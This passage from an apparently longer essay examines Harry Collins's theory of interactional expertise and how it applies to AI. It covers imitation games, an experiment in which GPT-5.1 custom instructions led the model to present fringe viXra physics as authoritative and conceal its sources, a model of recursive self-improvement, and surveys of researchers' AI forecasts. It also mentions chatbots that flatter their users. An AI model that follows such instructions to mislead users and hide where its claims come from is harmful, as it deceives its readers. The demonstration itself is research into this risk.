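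An independent group, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), pointed out in *The Modified Imitation Game* that some people in the blindness study had played more than one role, although the analysis treated every result as independent. In their own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once honestly and once posing as the other group. Other people then judged the transcripts one at a time. Like the earlier study, this one found evidence that people pick up a group's tacit knowledge through immersion, although the judges could not ask questions of their own.

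### Collins as a physicist

For Collins's own test, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered by email. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers and tried to say which were Collins's. Collins (2016) reports in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that seven of them could not tell and two thought he was the physicist. A news report of July 2006, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), gives the same figures, but other accounts differ. Orzel (2006), in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro*, a blog post prompted by an article in Slate, wrote that seven of the nine had picked Collins as the real expert. This counts the seven undecided judges as mistaken, which makes the result look much stronger than it was.

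One question concerned a theorist who predicts a wave that makes a ring of particles swell and shrink while staying circular. The respondents were asked whether a laser interferometer, which compares the lengths of two arms, could detect it. One said it could if the physicists added the strains in the two arms instead of subtracting them. The other said it depended on where the source was in the sky. Both answers take some thought about how the instrument works, and neither looks memorised.

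The rules favoured Collins. The questioner could not ask about mathematics or algebra, or about personal matters such as who had supervised his doctorate. The organisers edited out stylistic giveaways and told the judges to judge only the substance. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins said he could not really pass for a physicist without such limits. He added that some questions were new to him and gave him a fright, but he found he could work out the answers.

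By 2015 Collins was going to about one physics meeting a year, and he suspected that his expertise had faded. He arranged a second game with eight new questions. Collins answered them, along with three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who had written it, so the maximum total was 32.

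| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

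The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above astronomers who worked down the corridor. The groups were tiny, so a difference of one or two points means little, but the gap between the specialists and the astronomers is large. That gap supports Collins and Evans's decision to draw the boundary around specialists instead of scientists in general.

The columns also show that the marks depended heavily on the judge. The two social scientists who did not know the field gave everyone nearly the same mark. Collins later asked two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern, and on average they gave the specialists 22 and everyone else, including Collins, 18. Judges from outside the specialism mostly hear confident technical talk from specialists and non-specialists alike.

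Collins had marked himself above the physicists, and he investigated why. One question was what noise physicists would avoid by building a detector underground. He had answered that wind changes the density of the air, which pulls on the mirrors, and he thought the physicists had all got it wrong. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that effect to be small and now saw tiny ripples in the ground as the serious problem. Collins had missed the change because he no longer had lunch with them.

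He could repair a gap like that with a short conversation. It bothered him more that he no longer knew the people. In the first two days after the detectors picked up a signal in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 physicists and roughly knew only 20 of them, so he often could not tell how seriously to take a remark. Specialists use this kind of knowledge all the time. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves had been discredited, published a paper linking them to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it, though to an outsider it looked as if it might merit a Nobel Prize.

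### What a pass shows

A pass shows that specialists accept someone's talk as that of a fellow specialist. Collins and Evans do not require a pass for interactional expertise, because real games are messy and most of their results compare groups instead of individuals. A pass also does not show that a person would judge an open dispute correctly. A marker in the game knows roughly what a competent physicist would say, but in an open dispute competent physicists contradict each other, and a fluent outsider can speak for either side.

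In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American observatory with interferometers four kilometres long. Barish held that a forty-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins, borrowing a point from a disaffected LIGO scientist, asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into the instrument. It had not, although LIGO would need it. Barish conceded that the change could bring new noise, but only of a boring, technical kind. Collins had found a weak point, but he still denied that this gave him a vote, because "nothing turns on what I think," whereas Barish had to answer for the machine.

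Collins and Evans allow an interactional expert more influence when the public is in danger. They imagine a case in which gravitational waves cause cancer in people who live near power lines. The expert might then rightly press physicists to report doubts they would normally pass over. The physicists should tell the government that the remaining uncertainty matters more when lives depend on it, but they should not change their minds about the waves.

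None of this establishes how fluent a government adviser needs to be. A reviewer in American Scientist complained that Collins and Evans's book on the subject does not explain which experts a juror or a patient should trust, or how much interactional expertise is enough. The game can rank people by fluency, but only after somebody has chosen the field and found honest judges.

### Why Collins thinks computers fall short

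Collins wrote about AI long before he used the term "interactional expertise". He published *Artificial Experts* in 1990, and in the AI controversy he considered himself a "knowledge scientist", someone who studies how people come to know things. He returned to the topic in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) and *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2025).

Collins argues that knowledge belongs first to the group, because what physicists or tennis players understand grows out of what they do together and how they talk about it. An individual can acquire this knowledge without doing everything the group does. Collins's favourite example is the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who had been severely disabled from birth yet spoke fluently. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat had used her case against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that a computer could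 not be intelligent without a body. Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies, but still thought that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised. People learn a group's language by taking part in its conversation, and much of what they learn that way is tacit.

In 2026 Collins, the physicist Hartmut Grote, Simon Thorne and two others applied this argument to large language models in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They argue that a scientist has to know what not to read, and learns this through years of face-to-face contact. A language model has had no such contact and produces likely answers from the statistics of text. Its answers on technical subjects are usually acceptable because mainstream science dominates what people have written about them online. Everyday writing contains a great deal of prejudice, so developers have to adjust their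 models after training to fit acceptable values. Anyone who can remove unwelcome material this way can also add it, and Collins and colleagues call adding it "malignment".

This argument fits awkwardly with the strong interactional hypothesis. If a person can come to understand a practice through language alone, then a language model, which has taken in more language than any person, looks like a promising candidate to do the same. Collins therefore has to rely entirely on the difference between text and conversation. His best evidence that this difference matters is Weber's paper, which looked respectable in print, while only talk among physicists revealed that they ignored it. But talk gets written down, and Collins has described the paper's fate in several books and articles, from which a model could now learn it. A fairer test would use a paper that specialists have dismissed in conversation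 and that nobody has yet written about.

### The test of GPT-5.1

To show how easily malignment works, Collins and colleagues built two Custom GPTs using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that a user supplies with documents and instructions without altering the underlying model. One dealt with gravitational waves and the other with the fine structure constant, a number in atomic physics that experiments can measure but no accepted theory predicts. For each subject, specialists chose ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science. Collins and colleagues instructed the model to treat these papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and writing the instructions took a few more.

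Two experts then marked the answers out of ten. They gave the ordinary GPT-5.1 between 6 and 10 on each of five questions about the fine structure constant. In one answer, it said the constant had no known link to the Madelung constant, which describes crystals. The altered version said there was such a link, and both experts gave it 0. When asked whether gravitational waves exist, the ordinary version scored 7 and 9. The altered version scored 1 and 0 for an answer that called them oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum instead of ripples in spacetime.

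This is convincing as a warning to the public, because the altered answers were long and fluent, and the 2015 game suggests that a lay reader would have little chance of catching them. It is weaker evidence about what a language model lacks, because the instructions forbade the model to use the mainstream physics it had been trained on, and a physicist given the same instructions could have produced similar nonsense. The ordinary GPT-5.1 rejected the fringe claims without help. Collins and colleagues would attribute that to the amount of mainstream text online. They may be right, but to show it they would need to test a subject on which cranks have written more than physicists.

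They also tried a panel of language models on harder questions, including the one about the wave that makes a ring swell and shrink. The answers were bland, and some were bizarre, because they missed things that anyone working with the instrument knows, such as that nobody can turn a detector that size to face the source. In another prompt, Collins told the models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked for a paper about it. Only one or two of the models pointed out that neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that the signal from such a heavy system would be too low in frequency for LIGO to identify.

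These failures bear on interactional expertise more directly than the altered versions do, since a specialist would have caught the mistakes in conversation. But the prompt was for a write-up of a supposed discovery, not an opinion of it, and language models tend to follow their prompts. Collins and colleagues also say that the job of AI's critics is to produce as many demonstrations of failure as possible. Someone who looks for failures will find some, but those failures do not show how often the models fail.

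### Mathematics

GPT-5.1 was no longer a leading model by the autumn of 2026. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of 43 research-level problems. Epoch AI, which maintains the set, declared the tier saturated. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Outside mathematicians have had very little time to look at any of the manuscripts, and even when a proof is in Lean, somebody must confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

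If a fair number of these results hold up, they count against the idea that language models only reproduce accepted wisdom. They would also require Collins to revise part of the theory. He and Evans hold that everyone with contributory expertise also has interactional expertise, because people learn to do specialist work through the specialists' language. A model that contributes to mathematics, the one subject Collins's own questioner had to leave out, would either be fluent in it without any socialisation that Collins recognises or contribute without being fluent.

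Collins could reply as he did in his slides to BACON, an early program that found scientific laws in clean data. He objected that scientists spend their effort deciding through discussion which data to accept. A mathematical problem arrives already clean, and a proof checker can settle much of what mathematicians would otherwise have to argue out. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model could judge a disputed signal from a new detector, where physicists rely heavily on what they know about one another.

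### Which of his claims evidence could refute

Some of Collins's claims about language models are easy to test. He and his colleagues say that a model cannot tell which publications specialists take seriously. Someone could ask a current model to sort new papers, some sound and some cranky, and compare its judgments with those of physicists. Someone could also easily repeat the demonstration with viXra papers on newer models, which might refuse the instructions or warn the user.

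The Imitation Game could test whether language models have interactional expertise. In 1990 Collins called a Turing-type test a good one because it measures how well a machine fits into a network of people. A model could answer questions alongside a gravitational-wave physicist, with other physicists as judges. The marks experts gave GPT-5.1 are no substitute, because the experts were grading correctness on some fairly basic questions, not trying to tell a machine from a colleague. Until somebody publishes the results of such a game with recent models, we can say only that the models from Collins's panel talked like outsiders about interferometers and that newer ones may not.

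The claim that computers cannot be socialised is harder to test. If it means that no computer will ever talk as a socialised person does, a long run of passes would refute it. If socialisation just means growing up or working among people face to face, the claim is true of present language models by definition, and no performance could refute it. Collins and Evans admit a similar difficulty with the strong interactional hypothesis, since a defender can always say that someone who failed a game had too little immersion.

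### Where Collins belongs

In his own scheme, Collins has contributory expertise in the sociology of knowledge, where he has done original work for half a century. He has interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics, which physicists have checked twice and which he says is fading. His expertise on AI is harder to classify because it depends on the question. He is a specialist on how a newcomer learns what a community knows and whether written text can convey all of it, since that is his own subject. But he has only referred expertise on what the next generation of models will be able to do.

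Collins would be closer to speaking with authority about AI risk if he had interactional expertise in machine learning. Collins and Evans say that anyone who claims such expertise should ask how long they have spent talking with the specialists, and whether they know without being told which publications the specialists believe. Collins has debated AI for decades, but largely with philosophers and enthusiasts, and his accounts of that work describe nothing like the years he spent at physicists' conferences. His mistake about underground detectors came from ten years of looser contact with a field he had once known intimately, and machine learning has changed much faster than that field.

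## Social scientists and the kinds of question raised by AI's future

Collins studies how newcomers learn what a community knows. Other social scientists study how firms adopt machines, how regulators write rules or why organisations have accidents, and some of them also make claims about the future of AI. Whether they speak as experts or as citizens depends partly on the kind of question they are answering. In 2002 Collins and Evans classified sciences as well as experts, because they thought the right mix of specialists and public depends on the kind of science.

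### Four kinds of science

In what Kuhn called normal science, specialists have no major disputes and the subject is as settled as it ever will be. Officials can treat these specialists as consultants. Only a court case or a wider controversy is likely to reopen the matter, since lawyers can find fault with even the most routine procedure.

Golem science, named after the strong, clumsy clay creature of Jewish legend, could become normal science, but the core-set has not yet agreed. Collins and Evans's example was whether certain genetically modified potatoes affect the stomach linings of rats. They expected specialists to settle this eventually, and they wanted nobody outside the relevant laboratories and medical schools to influence the answer. Until then, the public should have more say over what to do than it has in normal science, because the specialists do not know the answer either.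 The public's say should shrink again as the core-set approaches agreement, perhaps over decades.

Historical science studies unique courses of events rather than repeatable tests. A laboratory can repeat an experiment that feeds potatoes to rats, but there is only one countryside in which to observe how genetically modified crops affect the ecology. Collins and Evans also put long-term weather forecasting and global warming in this category. They expected no agreement on such matters in the foreseeable future, because the systems are too complicated to model accurately and may be chaotic.

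A historical science is reflexive when the outcome also depends on what people do. The science of global warming is reflexive because future temperatures depend on how much fuel people burn, which depends in turn on unresolved political and ethical debates. Even a policy as small as household recycling can raise this difficulty. Collins and Evans asked whether recycling reduces greenhouse gases at all, given the environmental impact of collecting and processing the waste. The answer depends on how much fuel the lorries use, which an engineer can work out, but also on how many households will sort their rubbish.

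For such questions, Collins and Evans included sociology and the sciences of politics, policy and regulation in the technical phase. They wanted this expertise as well as citizens' ordinary political input. They also thought nobody could get near certainty in a reflexive historical science without social or cultural regulation, presumably because people's behaviour is easier to predict once they have bound themselves to a course of action.

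Global warming also shows a weakness in the scheme. Collins and Evans expected no early agreement about global warming, but climate scientists now agree that human emissions have warmed the planet. Future temperatures remain open because they depend on future emissions, so climate modellers calculate the warming that would follow from each of several emissions paths. They can agree on much of that while leaving the choice of path to others. It therefore works better to sort questions than whole fields, and to look for conditional questions within the reflexive ones.

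### Where four AI questions belong

Collins and Evans did not place any questions about AI in this scheme, so the placings that follow extend it.

Whether a model can do a task is a question for normal science when anyone can check the answer. People can run the model again, and once its developers stop changing it, what people say about it doesn't change what it can do. For harder tasks, the question belongs to Golem science. When a model fails, its developer can blame the testers' instructions, and when it passes, a critic can say that the test was too tidy, so the experimenter's regress returns. Researchers have disagreed in this way about whether AI speeds up programming. Joel Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that it made experienced developers less productive. In 2026, engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Cunningham,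 Althoff and seven other economists considered the engineers' figure very likely too high in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The developers and the engineers used different models, so AI may have slowed the first group and helped the second. The dispute is Golem science because more trials could settle it.

Whether current methods will keep improving is partly a Golem question. Researchers can measure how much better models get with more computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the relationship has stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale across many orders of magnitude. But methods improve only if somebody pays for the computers. AI companies finance their budgets largely from investors' expectations instead of current revenue, so belief in progress helps bring it about. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre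 projects in the first three months of 2026. What will happen, as opposed to what would happen with ten times the computing power, is therefore a reflexive historical question.

How fast AI will spread through the economy is also a reflexive historical question, because managers, workers, customers and legislators will decide it. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for a paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, but on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in the next three. Executives who expect a gain are presumably more willing to buy the software, so their forecasts affect the result. The question also resembles questions about cars and bicycles, because users help decide what those technologies become.

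Whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century is the clearest case of the four. The century will happen only once, and if governments heed a warning and no disaster follows, it will be hard to tell whether the warning helped prevent one or the danger was never real. Researchers can ask narrower questions that experiments might settle, such as whether a particular model tries to deceive its testers. Those answers matter, but they can't be combined into a probability of catastrophe this century, because they leave out how companies and governments will respond.

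### Which social scientists enter

Some social scientists belong in the technical phase as experts on all of these questions except what a model can do now. Collins and Evans deny that scientists have authority on public questions merely because they are scientists, and the same rule must apply to social scientists. A labour economist who has spent years watching firms adopt software has contributory expertise on how fast AI will spread. A sociologist of religion does not have that expertise, though she might have contributory expertise on how people come to trust a chatbot as a companion.

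People admitted to the technical phase cannot necessarily predict the future. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast the following five years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but find that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, as he conceded. They add that the prevalence of AI companions and some of the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen.

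Kokotajlo's forecast suggests that knowing the technology was not enough to foresee what people would do with it. It does not show that sociologists would have done better, and they may have been surprised too. Social scientists can more safely offer knowledge of how institutions respond to new machines. Collins and Evans treated the Cumbrian farmers as experts because of their knowledge of sheep and rainwater, and did not require them to forecast the contamination.

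### Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They expect AI to affect the economy profoundly but gradually, even if the models improve fast. AI benefits and harms people when it is deployed, not when it is developed, and a long chain of events separates the two.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies build it into a product, such as a code editor. Some individuals then adopt the product, for instance to create simple apps, and finally people adapt their habits and organisations to it. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrated the argument with an example from law. Creating the next language model is an invention and using it in a legal research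 tool is an innovation, but the tool has not spread until law firms adopt it in large numbers.

Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model does little to speed up the later stages, where people have to learn new routines or change the law. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

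Narayanan and Kapoor have contributory expertise on the early part of the chain. They run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, and know firsthand why a model that scores well on a test may make a poor product. For the rest of the chain, they rely on research from other fields. The theory of how innovations diffuse owes much to rural sociologists, who studied how farmers took up new seed. Economic historians worked out why factories gained little from electric motors until owners reorganized the work around them. Experience in computer science gives Narayanan and Kapoor only referred expertise on these subjects. They could have gained interactional expertise by spending enough time among the scholars who do this research, but citing the theory does not show that they did.

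Since the essay came out, they have also talked with many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries, who had been thinking along similar lines. In Collins and Evans's terms, these people are experience-based experts on adoption, and their agreement is some evidence for the essay's view. It would be stronger evidence if they had not come to the discussion after reading the essay, which probably attracted people already sympathetic to its view.

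The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to a similar misreading that they do not sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and only recommend treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. That recommendation still assumes that the earlier cases are a good guide. A historian can say how long factory owners took to reorganise around the motor, but that history cannot settle whether AI will follow the same course. The answer depends partly on whether an AI system could do much of the reorganising itself. Judging this requires someone who understands both the history and the models, which is why Collins and Evans wanted at least one group of experts to learn the other's language.

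People who expect rapid change can make the opposite mistake of ignoring institutions. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi criticise writers who imagine that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, will "dissolve the dross and cruft of human institutions". If ministries, courts and firms persist and shape what AI is allowed to do, the scholars who study them have knowledge that such forecasts leave out.

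Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction" and write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external" to those systems. In Collins and Evans's scheme, whether the limits *are* external is a question for the technical phase, and a scholar of regulation may know more about it than a programmer. Whether they *should be* external belongs to the political phase, where Narayanan and Kapoor's opinion counts the same as anybody else's, so a reader who accepts the first claim because of their expertise still needs a separate reason to accept the second.

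They also claim that people can control AI without first aligning it (giving it the right goals), and that this does not seem particularly hard. They acknowledge that their argument for this barely overlaps with their argument about diffusion. Evidence on how slowly law firms buy software therefore does not support the claim about control, which specialists in controlling AI systems need to assess.

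### Cunningham and colleagues on self-improvement

The view that outside limits will hold faces a harder test if AI can speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Cunningham and colleagues model some of those obstacles mathematically. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from mild feedback to full automation. They ask instead when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which its capabilities grow faster and faster without more outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power.

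The analysis starts from a standard model of economic growth, in which past discoveries may help researchers make new ones or may use up the easy ideas. An elasticity measures the net effect as the percentage change in the speed of new discovery when the stock of past discoveries rises by 1%. If that change is less than 1%, growth gradually fizzles out, and if it is more than 1%, growth accelerates. In ordinary industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1%. AI adds a second feedback loop, because better algorithms make more capable models, which can help to find better algorithms.

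With some simplifying assumptions, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

| Quantity | Value that Cunningham and colleagues use | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How much algorithms improve as research effort grows | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments each grow about threefold a year |
| How much research effort grows as models become more capable | Unknown | Almost no direct evidence |
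| How much more capable models become as algorithms improve | 6.5 | The historical relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests |

The middle quantity would have to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the question for Anthropic is whether switching from 4.7 to 4.8 gave it 15% more research.

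Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Their baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown any gain for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, so a fourfold gain comes to about 9% a point. This is below the threshold, which would have required a roughly twelvefold gain.

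However, the conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year that counts every source of improvement. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. Other corrections would have the opposite effect, since the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated and research effort has recently been growing faster than they assumed. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

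The paper's equations come from growth economics, in which its authors specialize, and its numbers come from people who measure AI models. Three of the nine authors work at METR or at Epoch AI, which maintains the index. Economists who work with such people every day have a good chance of acquiring at least interactional expertise in measuring AI models. This is close to the combination of expertise that Collins and Evans recommended for the scientists and farmers in Cumbria. The most important missing expertise is inside the AI companies. Outsiders have no data on how much the companies spend on running AI models for their own research, and Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would like the companies to release.

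Like climate modellers, they also hold outside inputs fixed and so ask a conditional question that evidence could settle. The reflexive part returns at the end of the paper, where they say political and social barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration "in its tracks". They mention the cancelled data centres and the Trump administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, but leave politics out of their equations. Someone who studies local protest or national regulation could improve that part of the argument more than another growth economist could.

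Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if such an acceleration begins. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, while hospitals and law firms change at their usual pace. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 remark that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement looks less secure. A year later, the economists' main estimate was that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself, but it seemed to be getting stronger.

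### Explaining why people believe in AI risk

Some social scientists study the people who worry about AI rather than AI itself. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of the epistemic culture of AI safety, or how its members produce knowledge and decide what to accept. They looked at online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

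Such a study does not settle whether AI is dangerous, just as Shapin's study of the phrenology dispute did not settle the anatomy of the brain, though readers who distrust AI safety may take it as a refutation. Belonging to a close community does not count against its members' expertise either. Collins and Evans regard expertise as the collective property of a specialist group, which people acquire by becoming part of it. Gravitational-wave physicists also train one another, meet at the same conferences and compete for the same money. Whatever the standing of AI safety as a specialism, a critic needs to identify a feature of its community that the physicists' community lacks, or one that would mislead physicists too.

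Explaining why people hold a belief can weaken the case for it. Suppose a reader gives a catastrophe a probability of 10% and then learns that a group of researchers expects one. If the researchers would be twice as likely to expect a catastrophe if one were coming as if one were not, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and the probability to about 18%. Now suppose a sociologist shows that funding and friendship would have led them to the same belief whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Their belief is then no evidence, and the reader should return to 10%. She has no reason to go lower, just as a thermometer stuck at 30 degrees does not show that the room is cold. She can still examine any arguments the researchers have published.

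The sociologist therefore has to show what would have happened to a researcher who reached the opposite conclusion, for instance whether the funder would have dropped him or his colleagues would have stopped citing him. The fact that somebody received a grant is not enough to show this. Collins and Evans suggest simpler checks that require little scientific knowledge. People can ask whether the person making a claim has made unreliable claims before, whether the claim is consistent with that person's other claims, and whether it is self-serving enough to cause concern.

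These checks matter most when a reader has to take a claim on trust. A critic can put her own numbers into Cunningham and colleagues' formula if she suspects that METR, which assesses AI risk and gave them financial support, wanted an alarming answer. Their main estimate was in any case on the less alarming side. She has no similar way to check the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. The engineers were judging work they had done themselves with a product their employer sells, which is a good reason to mark the figure down but not to conclude that the product gave them no help.

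The symmetry rule requires sociologists to explain disbelief in AI risk by the same types of cause as belief. Narayanan and Kapoor had built a reputation on deflating claims about AI before they wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which became the most influential work either had done. They are expanding it into a book. Companies that would have to pay for regulation also benefit when people doubt the danger. These facts might help explain why some people dismiss AI risk, just as grants and forums might help explain why others believe in it, but they don't show that either group is wrong.

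There is better evidence of a faulty process among some of the people Narayanan and Kapoor persuaded. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call this reaction strange, since their thesis predicts slow effects even if models improve rapidly. Readers who accepted the thesis because one product disappointed them were persuaded by something irrelevant to it, so their agreement neither strengthens nor weakens the case for it.

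Collins and Evans noticed in their own work how easily sociologists can fall into explaining only the side they consider mistaken. After suggesting that scientists had called in stage magicians for political convenience, they warned in a note that such an account could lead back to the sociology of error, in which sociologists explain deviant science differently from proper science. A sociologist studying the dispute over AI would make the same mistake by assuming from the start that the fears are foolish and looking only for the causes of fear, or by assuming that the danger is obvious and looking only for the interests behind denial.

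A sociologist who studies how people formed their opinions about AI, and does it well, becomes an expert on that subject, and interviews and archives can settle many of her disputes with colleagues. This expertise gives her no special standing to say whether the opinions are true. Her findings still bear on the future of AI, because people act on what they believe. Officials who accept warnings about AI may impose rules that make a catastrophe less likely, and investors who accept promises about its benefits pay for larger models. If she knows what would change the minds of either group, she can help forecast what they will do.

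## Machine learning researchers and the surveys of their opinion

Machine learning researchers build AI systems, so they seem better qualified than sociologists to predict their effects. Thousands of these researchers have estimated when AI will match people and how likely it is to end in disaster. The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. Collins and Evans did not write about these surveys, so using their theory to interpret the results extends the theory again.

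### Four surveys

In October 2023 AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at one of five leading conferences or in one journal to take a survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the answers of 2,778 respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The preprint was out by early January 2024 and the journal version in October 2025. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put the response rate at 15%.

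Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to ignore whether anyone would use the machines and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and found that the average reached 50% in 2047.

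An average of this kind can represent a view that no respondent holds. If half the researchers were sure that machines would reach the milestone before 2035 and the other half were sure it would happen after 2100, the average curve would stay at 50% for all the years in between. The real answers were not so neatly divided, but they varied enormously.

A smaller group of respondents estimated when machines could take over every occupation. That sounds like almost the same event as high-level machine intelligence, yet their average curve reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Respondents who got the question about occupations had first thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then about which job would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of obstacles. The forecast for high-level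 machine intelligence also depended on wording. It was 17 years away when the survey fixed the probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when it fixed the years and asked for probabilities.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake.

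| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, researchers' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether researchers are responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead. The last two surveys fit that habit, but in the first two, respondents expected to wait about 40 years. Later surveys could help decide between the two explanations, because the predicted date should keep receding if researchers are following the habit.

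Respondents to the surveys also estimated the chance of disaster. In 2023, assuming that high-level machine intelligence would exist, they divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. Other questions were directly about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023 the median answer to the most general of these was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

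### What authorship shows

A paper at one of these conferences is good evidence of contributory expertise in some part of machine learning. The author may have found a way to train models with less memory, or to recognise tumours in scans. Neither involves studying what AI will do to humanity over a century, and most machine learning authors do not work on that subject. In an earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine learning researchers reported, on average, moderate familiarity with AI safety research.

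On the long-run question, then, most respondents belong to what Collins and Evans call the wider scientific community. Their 2002 paper draws a specialism as a target, with the core-set as the bull's-eye, scientists without special knowledge of the dispute in the next ring, and the public outside. Collins and Evans then merge the middle ring with the public, because they think treating scientists as authorities outside their own specialism has often done damage.

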